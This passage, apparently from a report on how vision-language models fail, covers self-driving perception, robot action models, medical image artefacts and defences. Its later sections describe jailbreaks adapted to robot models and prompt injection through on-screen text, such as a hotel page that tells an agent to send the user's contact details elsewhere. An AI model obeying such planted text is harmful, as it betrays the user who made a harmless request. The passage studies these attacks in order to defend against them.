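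These scenes were clear, unlike Cheng and Li's blurred street photographs, so bad weather or a dirty lens could add further errors. It is less certain how well the simulated results apply to real streets. In a laboratory test on 168 real photographs, the probes for pedestrian presence were right 82% to 98% of the time, but the researchers did not repeat the blinker and direction tests on real images.

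### Robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is a projection-based VLM adapted for this. It has two vision encoders, DINOv2 and the CLIP-style SigLIP. A projector converts their combined features into visual tokens for a Llama 2 backbone, which predicts tokens that represent movements.

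Google DeepMind's RT-2, an earlier VLA, shows how a token can become a movement. It divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. If the range runs from a_min to a_max, step k (from 0 to 255) corresponds to

a = a_min + (k + ½) · (a_max − a_min) / 256

Suppose a gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right at a time. Each step is about 0.4 millimetres wide. If the model outputs step 200 when step 128 was correct, the gripper ends up 2.8 centimetres too far to the right. In a chatbot, the same kind of error would produce a wrong word, which a person could read and ignore. A VLA also normally has no movement token to signal that the picture is unclear.

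Such a model can fail without an attacker. In simulated tasks in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA succeeded about 69% of the time with a clear view and 48% when a plain grey patch covered 5% of the camera image. The patch contained no computed pattern, so it acted much like a sticker or a smudge on the lens. It covered a random part of the view, so some of the failures may have occurred because it hid something the robot needed to see.

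Pang and colleagues also found, in simulation and with still photographs, that a VLA can inherit adversarial weaknesses from the public VLM it was built on. The effect nearly disappeared when robot training had substantially changed the shared representation or when the component that generates movements smoothed out disturbances.

### Medicine

Medical images are often imperfect because patients move, equipment ages and low-dose scans contain noise. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory test on brain MRI scans, OCT scans of the retina and chest X-rays, with 200 images of each kind, half of them from patients with a disease. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

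The weak artefacts added to the images left them readable, while the strong ones made a diagnosis impossible. A good model should cope with the weak artefacts and report that the badly damaged images are unusable.

| | Brain MRI | Retinal OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.3% | −9.1% | −10.5% |
| Unusable images that the models recognised | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

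These losses are more serious than they look, because guessing would score 50%. For X-rays, a relative loss of 10.5% lowers average accuracy from about 60% to 54%, which removes more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. But the models were already too inaccurate on clean images to rely on.

In diagnosis, the encoder can fail on its own. BiomedCLIP, which gives probabilities for preset categories and writes no text, dropped to 46.6% accuracy on X-rays with weak noise. Image defects also increased errors in generated text, with MedGemma's stated reasoning contradicting its final diagnosis for 42.7% of X-rays with weak motion artefacts, compared with 20.4% of unaltered ones.

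The wording of the request also had a large effect. On X-rays with weak motion artefacts, GPT-4o detected disease in 80.9% of affected patients when it had to answer in a fixed format, but in only 33.1% when Cheng and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. But the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged only 5.1% of MRI scans ruined by noise when it had to use a fixed format, compared with 62.9% when it could answer freely. A hospital that asks only for "normal" or "diseased" may therefore get no warning that a scan is unusable.

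#### Newer commercial models

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, nine of them commercial, on 24,894 items covering seven types of medical image. This was also a laboratory test with artificial damage. Three radiologists set two levels for each type of damage, a lower one that left the diagnostic features intact and a higher one that made diagnosis difficult but still possible. They discarded items in which the damage had destroyed the evidence, so missing information shouldn't explain the errors.

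On damaged images, GPT-5 scored 64.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.1%, and the nine commercial models averaged 49.2%. Across all 40 models, damage lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, to 36.6%. That average doesn't support Liu and colleagues' description of a severe collapse that occurs mainly at the higher level. It combines both levels, so even if accuracy had not fallen at all at the lower level, it would have fallen by only about six points at the higher one. Accuracy may have fallen much further for individual models or types of damage.

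The overall score also gives equal weight to six categories that differ greatly in size. All the published treatment scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the category has only 52 questions. If so, one treatment answer changes a model's overall score by 0.3 points, so small differences between models mean little.

Doctors also need to know whether a model becomes less confident as the image gets worse. Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how consistent the answers were:

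C = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the answers and K is the number of options. The confidence C is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it spreads its choices evenly. With four options, nine identical answers and one different answer give a confidence of 0.77. The researchers then subtracted the model's accuracy from its average confidence, so a positive result means overconfidence.

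They report that models stay overconfident as images deteriorate, and they call this an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the finding that people with little skill often overrate themselves. Their definition is broad. If a model's accuracy fell by six points and its confidence by five, it would show the effect because the gap had grown by one point, even though the model had become noticeably less sure. Consistency also isn't quite the same as confidence, since a model can make the same mistake every time while assigning the correct answer a fair probability. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between repeated answers as a check on a diagnosis.

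A third laboratory test, *MedFM-Robust* (2026), found a far larger loss in one commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score on questions about medical images fell by 36.1 points from 67.0%. The scores of GPT-4o-mini and the specialised medical models fell by less than 8 points. In *MedQ-Deg*, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost an average of only 2.5 points across five categories of image damage. The 36.1-point loss is probably a worst case, because even the most harmful types of damage in *MedFM-Robust* lowered scores by only around 8 points, apparently averaged over the models. A hospital would need to test the particular model, scanner and task it plans to use.

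### Users who seek forbidden help

When a user wants help that a model should refuse, the language backbone's refusals fail first, and the image may be harmless or blank. The victim is usually someone else, such as the target of a fraud, but may be the user if the request is about self-harm.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. With a photograph attached, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered most of the harmful requests in one test, while Qwen3-VL-8B refused nearly all of those in another. Since two open models with broadly the same design can behave so differently, we can't infer much from either about a commercial product whose design is secret. Such a product may also have filters outside the model, which tests of open weights leave out. A high attack success rate against LLaVA is a good reason to test a commercial product but can't be used to estimate how often that product would fail.

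A robot can comply with a harmful request by acting on it. Pang and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues that adapted text jailbreaks to vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLM refuses in words, which a model that outputs only movements can't produce. Developers therefore can't assume that a VLA will refuse the requests its VLM backbone would refuse. They have to give the VLA a way to stop, and test that mechanism separately.

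### Instructions in a screenshot

A computer-use agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, uses the VLM to choose an action such as clicking or typing, and then carries out that action through software. The user's request is usually text, while everything on the screen arrives as an image, including web pages, advertisements and emails from strangers.

In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will process. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one page contains text telling AI systems to send the user's contact details to another address. The encoder may read this text correctly, but the language model fails if it treats the text as a command rather than as part of the page. This harms the user, who made a harmless request and may never have seen the text.

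The user's words and the words on the page end up in the same sequence of tokens, so the model has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. Training can teach it to give more weight to the user's request. But an agent that ignored all on-screen text would be useless, because it has to follow some of it, such as a form's instruction to enter a date in a certain format.

Models respond to words in images. In tests by Li and colleagues, harmful words written in an image made refusals more likely. But prompt injection exploits the same ability to act on text in an image. The attack does not depend on a projector, so natively multimodal models can also be vulnerable to it.

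An attacker could instead hide a computed pattern in an image on the page. The encoder would fail first, producing features that don't match what a person would see. Schlarmann and Hein's laboratory attacks on OpenFlamingo showed that such a pattern can control a model's output, but the attacks required full access to the model. Resizing or compressing the screenshot may also weaken the pattern, whereas readable text usually survives.

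Prompt injection can target medical models as well as agents. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) examined the threat in cancer medicine in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, and Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) looked at surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. In both settings, text that neither the patient nor the doctor wrote could harm the patient.

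#### Reading a success rate for an agent

A low success rate for a single attempt can still mean a high risk for a system that processes many pages. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same attack may keep failing or keep working on a particular agent. A useful evaluation therefore reports how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could change the attack after each failure.

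Evaluators should also state whether the agent merely mentioned the planted instruction or carried it out, since only carrying it out does damage. For a commercial agent, they have to test the whole product with its filters and confirmation steps switched on. They also have to report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because an agent that refused to open any web page would be immune to the attack but useless.

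### What people, sensors and permissions can catch

Human review works best when the reviewer has time and sees the original evidence. A radiologist who examines every scan can overrule a wrong diagnosis, but one who sees only the scans the model flags never sees the cases it misses. At GPT-4o's worst detection rate on X-rays with motion artefacts, reviewing only flagged scans would leave about 67 of every 100 affected patients unreviewed.

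Many physical systems act too quickly for this kind of review. Some VLAs produce up to 50 movement commands per second, so a person can supervise the task and press a stop button but can't approve each command. Computer-use agents are slower, and the software can require approval before the agent sends a payment or deletes a file. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and amount, because the planted text could also control what the agent writes in a summary.

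Other sensors can catch a VLM's perception errors if they fail under different conditions. Suppose a VLM misses 5% of pedestrians and a radar system also misses 5%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.25% of the time. If heavy rain affects both, so that the radar misses 40% of the pedestrians the VLM misses, that rises to 2%, eight times as high. A car that brakes whenever either one detects a pedestrian will also brake for the false alarms of both.

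A second camera connected to the same encoder is a weak check on the first, because the same blur or adversarial pattern may cause the same error with both. Radar can detect an obstacle and measure its speed whatever is printed on it, but it can't detect the color of a traffic light or which blinker is on. For these signals, a car needs a separate vision system or a driving policy that slows the car when uncertainty is high.

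Limited permissions don't prevent errors, but they reduce the damage. An agent that can read a user's calendar but can't send messages has no direct way to leak what it reads by email, whatever instructions appear in a screenshot. A robot with a cap on its speed and force will do less harm when it reaches for the wrong place. These limits work whether the error comes from a blurred lens or an attacker, and setting them doesn't require knowing how the model processes images.

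None of these measures does much against a user who wants harmful information, because that same user reviews the answer and gave the system its permissions. Protection then has to come from the model's refusals, covered above with other repairs, or from checks that the provider controls, such as filtering answers or limiting accounts that repeatedly make dangerous requests.
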